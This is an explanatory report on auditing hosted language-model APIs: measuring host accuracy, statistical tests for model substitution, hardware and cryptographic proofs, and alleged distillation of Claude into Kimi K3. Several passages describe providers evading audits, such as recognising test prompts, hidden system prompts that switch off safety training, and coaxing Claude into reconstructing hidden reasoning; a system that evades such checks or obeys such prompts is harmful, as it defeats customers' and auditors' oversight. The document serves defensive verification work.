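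Much of that gap comes from how the hosts handled requests rather than from the model's answers. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and marked them wrong if they still failed. Mancer rejected requests because of rate limits, and both low-scoring hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. The scores are therefore a fair measure of the service a customer gets, but not of what GLM-4.6 can do.

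Hosts also handled the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. These faults tend to disappear in the months after a release, but auditors usually want to test a model as soon as it comes out.

Since August 2026, Artificial Analysis has run three tests on each host and on its own copy of the official weights, covering tool calls, hard academic questions and recall from long documents. It repeats each test three or ten times and reports the host's score as a percentage of the copy's. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most hosts matched the copy to within the margin of error, and DeepSeek's own API scored slightly higher. Results varied more between hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, and the lowest-scoring hosts of both models produced only about half as many output tokens as the copy. Tight limits on output length or reduced reasoning effort would explain this better than damaged weights.

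A match in this index is weaker evidence than it looks. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* counts a host as matching if its 95% confidence interval includes the copy's score, so a host with erratic results and a wide interval passes more easily than a steady one. The long-document test has only 25 questions. The tests also overweight hard questions, which makes faults easier to find, but the percentages therefore overstate the loss on everyday tasks.

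### Moonshot's checks on other hosts

Moonshot began testing other hosts because users complained about K2's tool calls. It sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the answers with those from its own API. For each request it recorded whether the model called a tool, and combined the results into an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of requests where both services called a tool, $FP$ the number where only the other host did, and $FN$ the number where only Moonshot's API did. Moonshot also checked what share of the calls had the required format. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

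| Service | Model | F1 score | Tool calls | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | K2 Thinking | 76% on average against itself | 1,958 | 100% |
| Together | K2 Thinking | 73% or more | 1,893 | 84.6% |
| Chutes | K2 Thinking | 68.1% | 3,657 | 83.1% |
| Moonshot's API | K2 0905 | 84% on average against itself | 1,274 | 100% |
| vLLM | K2 0905 | 80% or more | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together | K2 0905 | 80% or more | 1,266 | 72.0% |
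| Nebius | K2 0905 | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

If two runs of Moonshot's own API each make about 1,958 calls, an F1 score of 76% means they disagree on roughly 940 of the 4,000 requests. Moonshot ran K2 Thinking at temperature 1.0, so much of this disagreement is ordinary randomness. Without the 76% baseline, an auditor could easily mistake a correct host for a faulty one.

Moonshot accepts any host that scores above 73% for K2 Thinking. That is a low threshold, because a host that called a tool on every request would score 65.7%. Chutes came close to doing that. Its figures imply that it made about 98% of the tool calls that Moonshot's API made, plus about 1,745 that the API didn't make.

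The format column shows a problem with using the developer's API as the reference. Plain vLLM, running the published K2 0905 weights, got the format right 76% of the time. Moonshot advises hosts to add guided encoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. Several hosts reached 100%, so they could avoid the errors without changing the weights. Moonshot's own 100% probably depends as much on its service as on its model.

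Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduced a broader successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6. The verifier tests image input, long mathematical answers and coding as well as tool calls, and a full run took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. A preliminary check, described in EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, sends requests with the wrong temperature or top-p and passes a host only if it rejects them. This protects ordinary users, but a host that passes will also reject the temperature-zero tests an auditor might want to run.

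The verifier launched with scores for Moonshot's API only and a promise to publish a leaderboard of other hosts. Moonshot competes with the companies it grades, so it matters that most of the tests are public and that others can run them, though the coding test is an exception.

### Worse answers without a visible cause

When a host of open weights has a fault, users can compare its output with that of other hosts or private copies. Azure's low score stood out within days because six other hosts had scored 93.3%. Users of Anthropic's closed models had much less to compare against when they began to complain in August 2025 that Claude's answers had become worse.

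Anthropic opened an investigation at the end of the month. In Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status notice, it told users on 12 September that it had found the causes, and it explained them five days later in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). There were three overlapping faults:

- **Misrouted requests:** from 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. About 30% of the people using its coding tool, Claude Code, in this period had at least one message misrouted.
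- **Corrupted output:** from 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
- **A compiler bug:** a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

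Benchmarks were poorly suited to finding these faults. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a 200-question test would include one or two of them. Even if both answers were wrong, the score would drop by at most a point, and Epoch AI saw scores on a test of about that size vary by several points without any fault. Anthropic's evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

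Amazon and Google also serve Claude, and the corrupted output and the compiler bug didn't affect their services. An outsider who had sent the same prompts to all three services might have found that the trouble was on Anthropic's side, but couldn't have told a compiler bug from a deliberate switch to a cheaper model. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and its account of the faults is detailed and plausible, but users can't verify either.

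### What an auditor has to record

The set-up that Artificial Analysis publishes for its copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good start. It lists eight B200 chips, the versions of the serving program and of NVIDIA's software, the precision of each part of the model, and the launch options, including the parser for tool calls. It identifies the weights by the name of their online repository, where a developer can replace files, so a file hash would be safer. A full record looks like this:

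| | Auditor's own copy | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hashes of all weight files | Host, exact model name, date and time of every request |
| Input | The full text after the chat template, with tool definitions | Messages, system prompt and tool definitions as sent |
| Settings | Temperature, top-p, random seed, reasoning effort, length limits | The same, and which of them the host rejected |
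| Software | Program version, launch options, parsers, whether batch invariance was on | Whatever the host discloses, and any service in between, such as OpenRouter |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips, how they share the model, precision | Whatever the host discloses |
| Output | Every answer with its token count and stop reason, plus errors and retries | The same |
| Repeats | Number of runs and the spread of their scores | The same |

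Batch-invariant software can make even sampled answers repeatable when the random seed is fixed. SGLang derives its random choices from the seed, so the same input and seed give the same text at any temperature. A second auditor with the same files, software and hardware can then check the first auditor's results token by token.

On a hosted service, the second auditor can only check whether the new scores fall within the spread of the old ones. If they don't, the host may have changed something or the first test may have been wrong. The saved answers help the auditor determine which, because a host usually can't rerun the old version on request after changing its software.

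## Can an outsider tell which model a hosted API is serving?

An honest host's answers can differ from a reference copy's because of software, settings or rounding. A host can also answer with a different model, and some providers say openly that they do. Claude Fable 5, for example, falls back to another model on some prompts. Customers can evidently tell when this happens, since Moonshot AI counted the cases in its coding comparison. An auditor checking whether a provider follows its stated fallback policy needs prompts that trigger the fallback, and questions about harmless subjects probably never would.

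In model substitution, a host serves a different or altered model under the advertised name without saying so. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes two motives. A smaller or more heavily quantized model costs less to run, and a busy host may send requests to whichever version has spare capacity.

Model substitution seems to be common among resellers. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang and co-authors surveyed 17 companies that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. They examined 24 endpoints closely (an endpoint is one model as offered by one host), and 11 of them (45.8%) failed an identity check. In one case, a reseller served GLM-4-9B, a small open model, under the name GPT-5.

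### Comparing two sets of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) treat this as the standard statistical problem of testing whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. For an open-weight model, one set comes from the host and the other from a reference copy.

1. The auditor picks the prompts. The main version of the test has 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asks for a continuation.
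2. The host and the reference copy each answer every prompt ten times, at temperature 1 and with at most 50 tokens per answer. That gives 250 answers from each.
3. The auditor compares answers to the same prompt in pairs, using a string kernel, which is a function that scores how alike two texts are.
4. From these scores the auditor calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart the two sets are.
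5. If the MMD is above a threshold, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

The kernel counts the positions at which two texts $y$ and $y'$ have the same token, or the same character if the host returns only plain text:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

With $P$ for the reference copy's answers and $Q$ for the host's, the MMD sets the average similarity within each source against the average similarity between them:

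$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

Suppose the reference copy answers a prompt with "red car" half the time and "red bus" the other half, while the host always writes "red bus". On average, two answers from the reference copy match in 1.5 word positions, two answers from the host match in 2, and an answer from the reference copy matches one from the host in 1.5. The MMD is $1.5 + 2 - 2 \times 1.5 = 0.5$. The MMD would be 0 if the host also wrote each answer half the time.

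Even two sets of answers from the same model will differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the auditor can mix all the answers to each prompt, split them at random into two new sets, and calculate the MMD again, perhaps a thousand times. If the original MMD is higher than 95% of the shuffled values, the auditor flags the host, accepting a 5% risk of flagging an honest one.

This kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. A model that writes "red car" and "blue bus" equally often has an MMD of 0 from one that writes "red bus" and "blue car" equally often. Gao and colleagues also tried kernels without this limitation, but those need many more answers to detect a difference.

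In simulations with access to the tokens, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to its outputs so that it can recognise them later. When an API returns only characters, as many do, the results depend heavily on what the host has changed. The test detected a four-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B every time, but an eight-bit copy only 7% of the time, hardly more often than it would wrongly flag an unmodified model. It always detected a model from another family.

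In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that nine hosts advertised as serving one of four Llama models from Meta, and flagged 11. These were all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two hosts had disclosed changes that affect the output. Together mentioned quantization, and Fireworks mentioned reusing stored answers. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers state that they worked independently of the company, and they published their code and data.

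These results are two years old, and they don't establish that 11 endpoints were running the wrong model. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the reference copy's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's do. But the three sample answers printed for Perplexity all credit a book to the same publisher and year, while the reference copy's three don't. A lower temperature would cause this kind of repetition, so Perplexity could have failed the test with the right weights and a different temperature setting.

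### When only some answers come from another model

A host can substitute a share $q$ of its answers and leave the rest alone. If $A$ stands for the other model's answers, the host's answers are now a mixture, and

$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P,\ (1-q)P + qA\big) = q^2\, \mathrm{MMD}(P, A)$$

Take the host in the example, but let it use its "red bus" model for only a tenth of requests. It now writes "red bus" 55% of the time, where the reference copy writes it 50% of the time, and the MMD falls from 0.5 to 0.005. (Many papers use the name MMD for the square root of this quantity, which falls in proportion to $q$.)

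With $N$ answers from each side, chance alone produces values of around $c/N$, where $c$ is a constant. The signal must exceed that, so $N$ must grow in proportion to $1/q^2$. At $q = 0.1$, the auditor needs about 100 times as many answers as for full substitution, or 25,000 instead of 250.

The Wikipedia test cost 14 cents on the most expensive endpoint in the 2024 audit, so the larger version would have cost only $14. For Kimi K3, 25,000 answers of 50 tokens cost about $19 through Moonshot's API and about $110 on the rented cluster priced earlier. Repetition is a bigger problem than cost, because the host would receive each of the 25 fragments a thousand times, and customers don't send requests that way.

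Cai and colleagues tested the mixing case on Llama models with 70 billion parameters. When 20% of the answers came from an eight-bit copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than for an honest host. By the formula, they would have needed 25 times as many answers to detect the mix as reliably as full substitution.

They found that simpler methods are no better at detecting quantization:

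- Text classifiers, trained on 10,000 examples from each version, guessed whether an answer came from the original or the eight-bit copy. They were right 49 to 52% of the time, and a coin would have managed 50%.
- A model that is asked for its name usually gives its family and developer but not its size or precision. A hidden system prompt can also make it give another name.
- Benchmark scores barely moved. On GPQA-Diamond, the eight-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 33.2% and the original scored 29.6%, so an auditor would have taken the altered model for the better one.

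Log-probabilities are much more informative, since even small changes to the weights shift them. But different chips and software also shift them, and many hosts return only a few or none. A host can also stop returning them to avoid scrutiny.

Hosts can also recognise a test and treat it differently from ordinary traffic. Any method with a fixed, public list of prompts is vulnerable to this, including every well-known benchmark. Tests are harder to recognise when their prompts look like everyday use, and two newer tests rely on such prompts.

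### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and send each one to the host only once. The reference copy does most of the work:

1. It answers each prompt 100 times, so there are 10,000 reference answers in all.
2. For every token of every answer, including the host's, the auditor looks up its rank in the reference copy's list of possible next tokens, where 1 is the likeliest. The average of the logarithms of these ranks is the answer's score. A high score means unusual wording for this model.
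3. The auditor notes the share $r$ of the reference answers that score lower than the host's answer and breaks ties at random.

If the host runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same source, and $r$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With another model, the 100 values tend to bunch together. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the bunching. With the $n$ values in ascending order as $r_{(1)}, \dots, r_{(n)}$,

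$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( r_{(i)} - \frac{i - 0.5}{n} \Big)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

For two prompts, perfectly even values would be 0.25 and 0.75, which give $W = 0.04$. Values of 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.50.

To measure how well the test detects partial substitution, Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. They ran MMD with the same limit of 100 requests.

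| Substitute for the original | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B at four bits | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B at four bits | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B at four bits | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B at eight bits | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B at eight bits | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B at eight bits | 5% | 9% |

Both tests have a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, so neither is much use against eight-bit copies. The models tested are also small and dense, and Kimi K3's weights are already four-bit, so this table doesn't show how well either test would detect a 2.5-bit copy of Kimi K3.

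Zhu and colleagues also ran the same weights on two kinds of chip. The rank test raised an alarm in 6 to 9% of trials and MMD in 8 to 14%, so ordinary hardware differences can push the false-alarm rate well above the intended 5%. Formatting differences can have a larger effect. Hugging Face's service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position, and MMD flagged Mistral 7B every time. Restoring the space lowered the rate to 21%.

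The rank test needs the reference copy's full ranking of tokens, so the auditor has to run the weights. For K3, 10,000 answers of up to 30 tokens would cost roughly $27 on the rented cluster, not counting setup time.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses much less text. Bruckner asks a model for a random number between 1 and 100, a favourite colour, the result of a coin flip and seven similar things, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and a model's most common answer to a question typically made up 71% of its answers. The preferred answer and the strength of the preference vary enough between models to serve as a fingerprint.

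The distance between two fingerprints is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the questions:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy in bits, which measures how unpredictable the answers are. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model outputs "heads" 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, the divergence is about 0.15.

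Bruckner collected fingerprints of 165 models through OpenRouter for $34.44, or 21 cents each. He split each model's answers into two halves and tested whether each half was closer to the other than to other models' answers. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts wrong ones, was 10.6% with eight of the 40 questions (about 120 requests) and 7.3% with all 40 (about 600 requests).

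An error rate of 7.3% is too high to justify an accusation. Suppose an auditor tests 100 endpoints and ten are serving the wrong model. The test will flag about nine of those ten, along with six or seven of the other 90, so about two in five accusations will be false. The test makes more sense as a cheap first check to help the auditor decide where to spend money on a better one.

The real error rate may also be higher. The two halves came from the same service, which leaves out most of the variation between hosts, and most of the wrong models were unrelated ones rather than quantized copies of the right one. When Bruckner compared different hosts of the same model, 10 of 34 pairs differed as much as different models do. Some of those hosts may have been substituting models, or the fingerprint may be sensitive to harmless differences between hosts. Such differences don't as easily explain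 why a flagship endpoint sold under a proprietary brand had the same fingerprint as an open-weight Qwen model.

The method requires answers without reasoning, so Bruckner had to leave out models whose reasoning can't be switched off. At launch, that would have ruled out K3 on Moonshot's own API, though not on a host like Together that runs it with reasoning off.

### Services that return only tool calls

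Some agent services return even less, passing on the model's tool calls without the surrounding text. Wang and colleagues therefore compare which tools a model chooses.

Their test puts the model in 20 situations, each with a neutral request, such as sending an email, and several tools that would do the job equally well, such as one each for Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The tools appear in random order, with descriptions of the same length. The auditor runs every situation 50 times, records the choices, and compares them with a reference using MMD. The kernel is 1 if two runs of the same situation chose the same tool, and 0 otherwise.

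On 36 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, the test distinguished all 630 pairs and never flagged a model compared with itself. With only 36 of these self-comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 8%. The older text-based MMD test also distinguished all 630 pairs, so the new test has no advantage in telling different models apart.

The tool test's advantage appears when a host adds its own system prompt. Across five models set up this way, it raised a false alarm 7% of the time, compared with 53% for the rank test and 67% for the text-based MMD test. A system prompt changes a model's wording a lot but has little effect on its preference for one email tool over another.

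Whether those alarms were false depends on what the host promised. Wang and colleagues test whether the weights are the advertised ones, so a host that adds a system prompt still passes. Zhu and colleagues' rank test is meant to detect, among other things, a hidden system prompt that switches off a model's safety training, and its average detection rate was 86 to 90%. A customer who wants the plain model would want the alarm in both cases. An auditor could run both kinds of test. If the text differs but the tool choices don't, an added prompt is a likely cause. The host's reported input token count is another clue, because hidden text can make it larger than the auditor's prompt would explain.

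### Proofs that need the host's help

A host that cooperates can offer better evidence than its answers.

**Trusted hardware.** Some recent NVIDIA chips can run a model in a sealed-off area that the host's staff can't alter. The hardware signs a record of the software and weights it loaded, and a customer can compare the hash in that record with the hash of the published files. In a test by Cai and colleagues with an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip, this reduced speed by 15% for a single request but only 3% with 64 requests at once. A model like K3 runs on many chips that constantly exchange data, so the slowdown could be quite different. Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host.

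In principle, a host can use a cryptographic proof to show that it ran a given computation, without revealing the model's weights. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters; K3 has about 41,000 times as many.

**Activation and token checks.** The host sends a short code computed from the model's activations along with each answer. An auditor with the weights runs the same text through a reference copy in a single pass and checks whether the codes agree. TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published in 2025, computes the codes with locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar inputs similar codes. An ordinary file hash wouldn't work because the slightest rounding difference changes it completely. If the host discloses its random seed, the auditor can also compare the tokens. Near-ties between candidate tokens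 will cause a few mismatches, but a different model would cause many more.

In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) limit the computation by requiring proof for only a few randomly chosen answers. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a hash that fixes them without revealing them. For every request, it records the scores behind each choice the model makes, about a kilobyte per token, and sends the customer a hash of that record. The auditor poses as a customer and asks for proof only after receiving the answer, when the provider can no longer change the record.

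The proof recalculates the answer at full precision and reports how far the recorded scores are from the exact ones. In an MoE model, the record includes the experts the router selected, and the recalculation has to use the same ones. Otherwise, when two experts are nearly tied, the recalculation could select a different one and make an honest host appear dishonest.

The table shows the share of choices at which the recorded and exact probabilities differed by more than 0.1 in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

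| Model | Honest 16-bit run | Eight-bit run | Smaller model in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (dense) | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B (dense) | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (MoE) | 0.074% | 5.5% | not run |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (MoE) | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not run |

The gaps are wide, including for the MoE models. Recording the scores slowed the service by 1% or less, but each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the answer it checked. The prototype also produced its proofs inside trusted hardware on an ordinary processor, so the abstract's claim that the method works "without trusted hardware" is true of the GPUs but not of the system the researchers measured. A purely cryptographic version would be much slower still.

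Random audits work well because a cheat has to be lucky every time. Suppose a service answers 30,000 requests, substitutes 1% of them, and has to prove a random 1%, which is 300 answers. If every check is reliable, the probability of catching at least one substitution is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

Real checks are less reliable than that. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a single check caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller model, and between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from an eight-bit copy. If a check catches a share $d$ of substituted answers, the probability of catching at least one becomes $1 - (1 - 0.01d)^{300}$, which is 72% for $d = 0.42$ and 4% for $d = 0.013$. To get back to 95% in the worst case, the auditor would need to check about 23,000 of the 30,000 answers.

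Guo and colleagues aim to detect cheating on a larger scale. They assume that a dishonest host alters at least 10% of its answers, since altering fewer would hardly save it any money. At that rate, about 3,000 audits are enough even if each has only a 1% chance of catching an altered answer. They estimate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest answers would raise a false alarm. They had to extrapolate this rate statistically because they ran only a few thousand honest requests, none of which raised one.

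The method could also help detect overcharging for hidden reasoning. Many services bill for reasoning tokens without showing them, so customers can't tell from the answer whether the host has inflated the count. A proof would have to account for every token. Guo and colleagues argue this mathematically but didn't test it separately.

### Services that show only a summary of the reasoning

Some services replace the hidden reasoning with a short summary. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes watermarking that summary. Its system, SUMMARK, again needs the provider's help.

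The auditor uses a secret key to assign each model its own set of words, about 30% of the vocabulary. An adapter, a small add-on to the weights, makes the model use those words a little more often when it writes summaries. To test a service, the auditor counts those words in the summaries it returns. Suppose genuine summaries of 100 words contain 50 words from the set on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A summary with 30 is four standard deviations below that average and probably came from a different model.

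With thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate, SUMMARK detected 87% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the pair of models and the subject. Deleting or reordering parts of the summary made almost no difference. Translating it into another language and back cut the average detection rate on mathematics problems to 79% and the lowest to 57%. In the worst case, a different model trained to imitate genuine summaries passed as the real one 63% of the time. The main tests covered four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

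Even a perfect result would show only that the advertised model wrote the summary. The provider could still use a cheaper model to write the answer. This is a serious gap because customers mostly care about the answer, and the researchers say that closing it requires something like trusted hardware.

### Why closed models are different

All of these tests compare a service with a reference the auditor already trusts. With open weights, the reference is a copy whose file hashes match the published ones. The developer's official API can serve as the reference when testing a reseller of a closed model. Wang and colleagues sampled nine OpenAI models through the official API, and their test matched each model with itself and distinguished the two models in all 36 pairs.

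Outsiders have no independent original to compare the official API with. A commitment like IMMACULATE's can show that a company keeps using the same weights, but outsiders who have never seen those weights can't tell whether they belong to the model the company described and tested.

Outsiders can still check whether a closed API has changed over time. In Gao and colleagues' test, $P$ then stands for answers saved some months ago and $Q$ for new answers to the same prompts. The MMD rises if the company has switched models in between. The test can't detect a cheaper model that the company has served since the first day, because both sets of answers come from that model and the MMD stays near zero.

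The comparison is quite sensitive to updates. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for one pass through 1,000 examples and detected the change more than half the time. The test worked even when they trained the model on code and prompted it with Wikipedia text, so an auditor doesn't have to guess which subject an update has affected.

An alarm shows that something has changed but does not identify the cause, which could be new weights, a new system prompt or a software fault. Rare faults are also hard to detect this way. When Anthropic's misrouting began in August 2025, it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. By the $1/q^2$ rule, detecting it would have taken about 16,000 times as many answers as detecting the same kind of fault in every request.

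An auditor who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day can expect about 18 false alarms a year. Repeating the test after each alarm helps only if the auditor uses new answers from both the old version and the current one. The company may have withdrawn the old version by then, so the auditor needs to save several separate sets of its answers at the start.

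## What do published weights leave unverified?

An auditor can use published weights to check a host's model against the original. But the auditor can't tell from the weights alone whether people are using that model, what its developer trained it on, whether it has behaviour that no test has triggered, or what people do with their copies.

### The version people use

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight MoE model with 128 experts. Its launch announcement, quoted by Willison, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. That score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download.

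LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. The Decoder (2025) noted that the answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the public version. AINews reports that this version did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* ranks it 32nd, but the source for that figure is a post on X.

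Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions. According to VentureBeat, former Meta researcher Yann LeCun later admitted the company had used several specialised versions to inflate its benchmark scores.

Because the weights were published, LMArena could put the public version through the same voting. But safety tests on the public version would have revealed little about the model that scored 1417. To match a leaderboard score to a file, outsiders need the hashes of the files that the leaderboard tested.

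A company can also answer its customers with someone else's model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot silently forwarded requests from Kimi users to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, most of them sent to its Opus models through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment. The evidence comes from a competitor's logs, which outsiders can't inspect. If Anthropic is right, an audit of the downloaded Kimi weights would not have revealed that Claude was answering those requests.

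The identity tests described earlier could miss it too. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar, but only to selected users of coding tools such as Claude Code, whom DeepSeek recognised by strings in their requests. An auditor who sent plain prompts through the ordinary API would probably have received answers from DeepSeek's own model and found nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the auditor would have to send test requests through the same coding tools.

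Filters are a separate problem, because they aren't in the download at all. For an output filter, the chance that a harmful request gets a harmful answer through the service is

$$P(\text{answer delivered}) = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{model complies})$$

Agarwal's runs of K3 on an unfiltered host couldn't show how well Moonshot's filter works. Suppose a model complies with 40% of the harmful requests in a test. If a service's filter misses 5% of those answers, the service delivers harmful answers to 2% of the requests. If the filter misses half, the service delivers them to 20%. Testing the model without the filter gives 40% in both cases.

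A developer can also publish the weights of its safety filter, as Meta has done with Llama Guard. Auditors can then measure how often the filter misses harmful content. They still have to send requests through the service to find out whether the company runs that filter and how strict its settings are.

### Was Kimi K3 trained on Claude?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic forbids unauthorised distillation of Claude. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* puts Moonshot's share at more than 3.4 million.

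The dispute resumed when K3 came out in July. A screenshot circulated in which K3 called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 did so in a significant share of its answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, then said that Moonshot AI had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, and had built an internal platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports similar accusations from other senior officials. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, however, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT.

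Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that US officials had shown no evidence for the accusation, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*.

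More detailed claims followed in September. An advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, it accused Moonshot of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025 for its Kimi models. Anthropic's misuse report put Moonshot's exchanges with Claude at over 23 million between May and July 2026. It also alleged that Moonshot recovered Claude's hidden reasoning, which the API replaces with a coded reference. Moonshot allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and prompted Claude to turn them back into text.

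If the logs are accurate, Moonshot collected Claude's output on a large scale and used some of it for training. The agencies may have relied partly on the same companies' records, so their advisory isn't necessarily independent confirmation. The narrower claim about Fable has weaker support, because Anthropic's report doesn't mention K3 and the Moonshot traffic it describes went mostly to Opus. The only attempt on Fable in the report was by Z.ai, which gave up. Some of the 23 million exchanges must also have come too late for K3, which launched on 16 July.

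How much K3 owes to Claude is a separate question. The agencies, as quoted by CyberScoop, call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The newsletter writer Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3's capability but accounts for nowhere near all of it. He attributes many of K3's gains to its size and notes that a preliminary estimate of its capability falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. That estimate is consistent with a modest contribution from Claude, but also with a large one if the earlier models on the trend line benefited from distillation too.

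### What K3's weights can add

With the weights, anyone can calculate exactly how likely K3 is to call itself Claude, without a hidden system prompt affecting the result. A high probability would be weak evidence of distillation, because a model can also learn the name from the many conversations with Claude on the web. Comparing K3's parameters with Claude's wouldn't help much even if Anthropic published them, because in distillation the student model trains on the teacher's text and can have a completely different architecture.

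A much better test would combine K3's weights with Anthropic's logs:

1. Anthropic picks 1,000 questions that the suspect accounts asked, along with the answers that Claude gave them.
2. It has the same version of Claude answer each question 99 more times under the same settings.
3. It runs all 100 answers to each question through K3 and calculates the average log-probability per token, much as Cooper and colleagues scored passages from books.
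4. It counts how often the delivered answer is among the ten that K3 finds likeliest.

If K3 never trained on the delivered answers, each is another sample from Claude and has a 10% chance of being in the top ten. About 100 of the 1,000 answers would then rank in the top ten, give or take 20, and chance wouldn't explain 200. Outsiders would need the questions and answers to check the result, and Anthropic may not be free to publish its customers' text.

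A positive result would show that Claude's answers had reached K3's training data. It wouldn't show who had collected them, since Anthropic says resellers also record conversations and sell them to AI companies. A negative result wouldn't clear Moonshot, which could have rewritten the answers before training on them, or used Claude only to grade K3's own answers, which would leave no Claude text to recognise. To measure how much Claude's output improved K3, someone would have to train K3 again without it, and only Moonshot has the data and code to do that.

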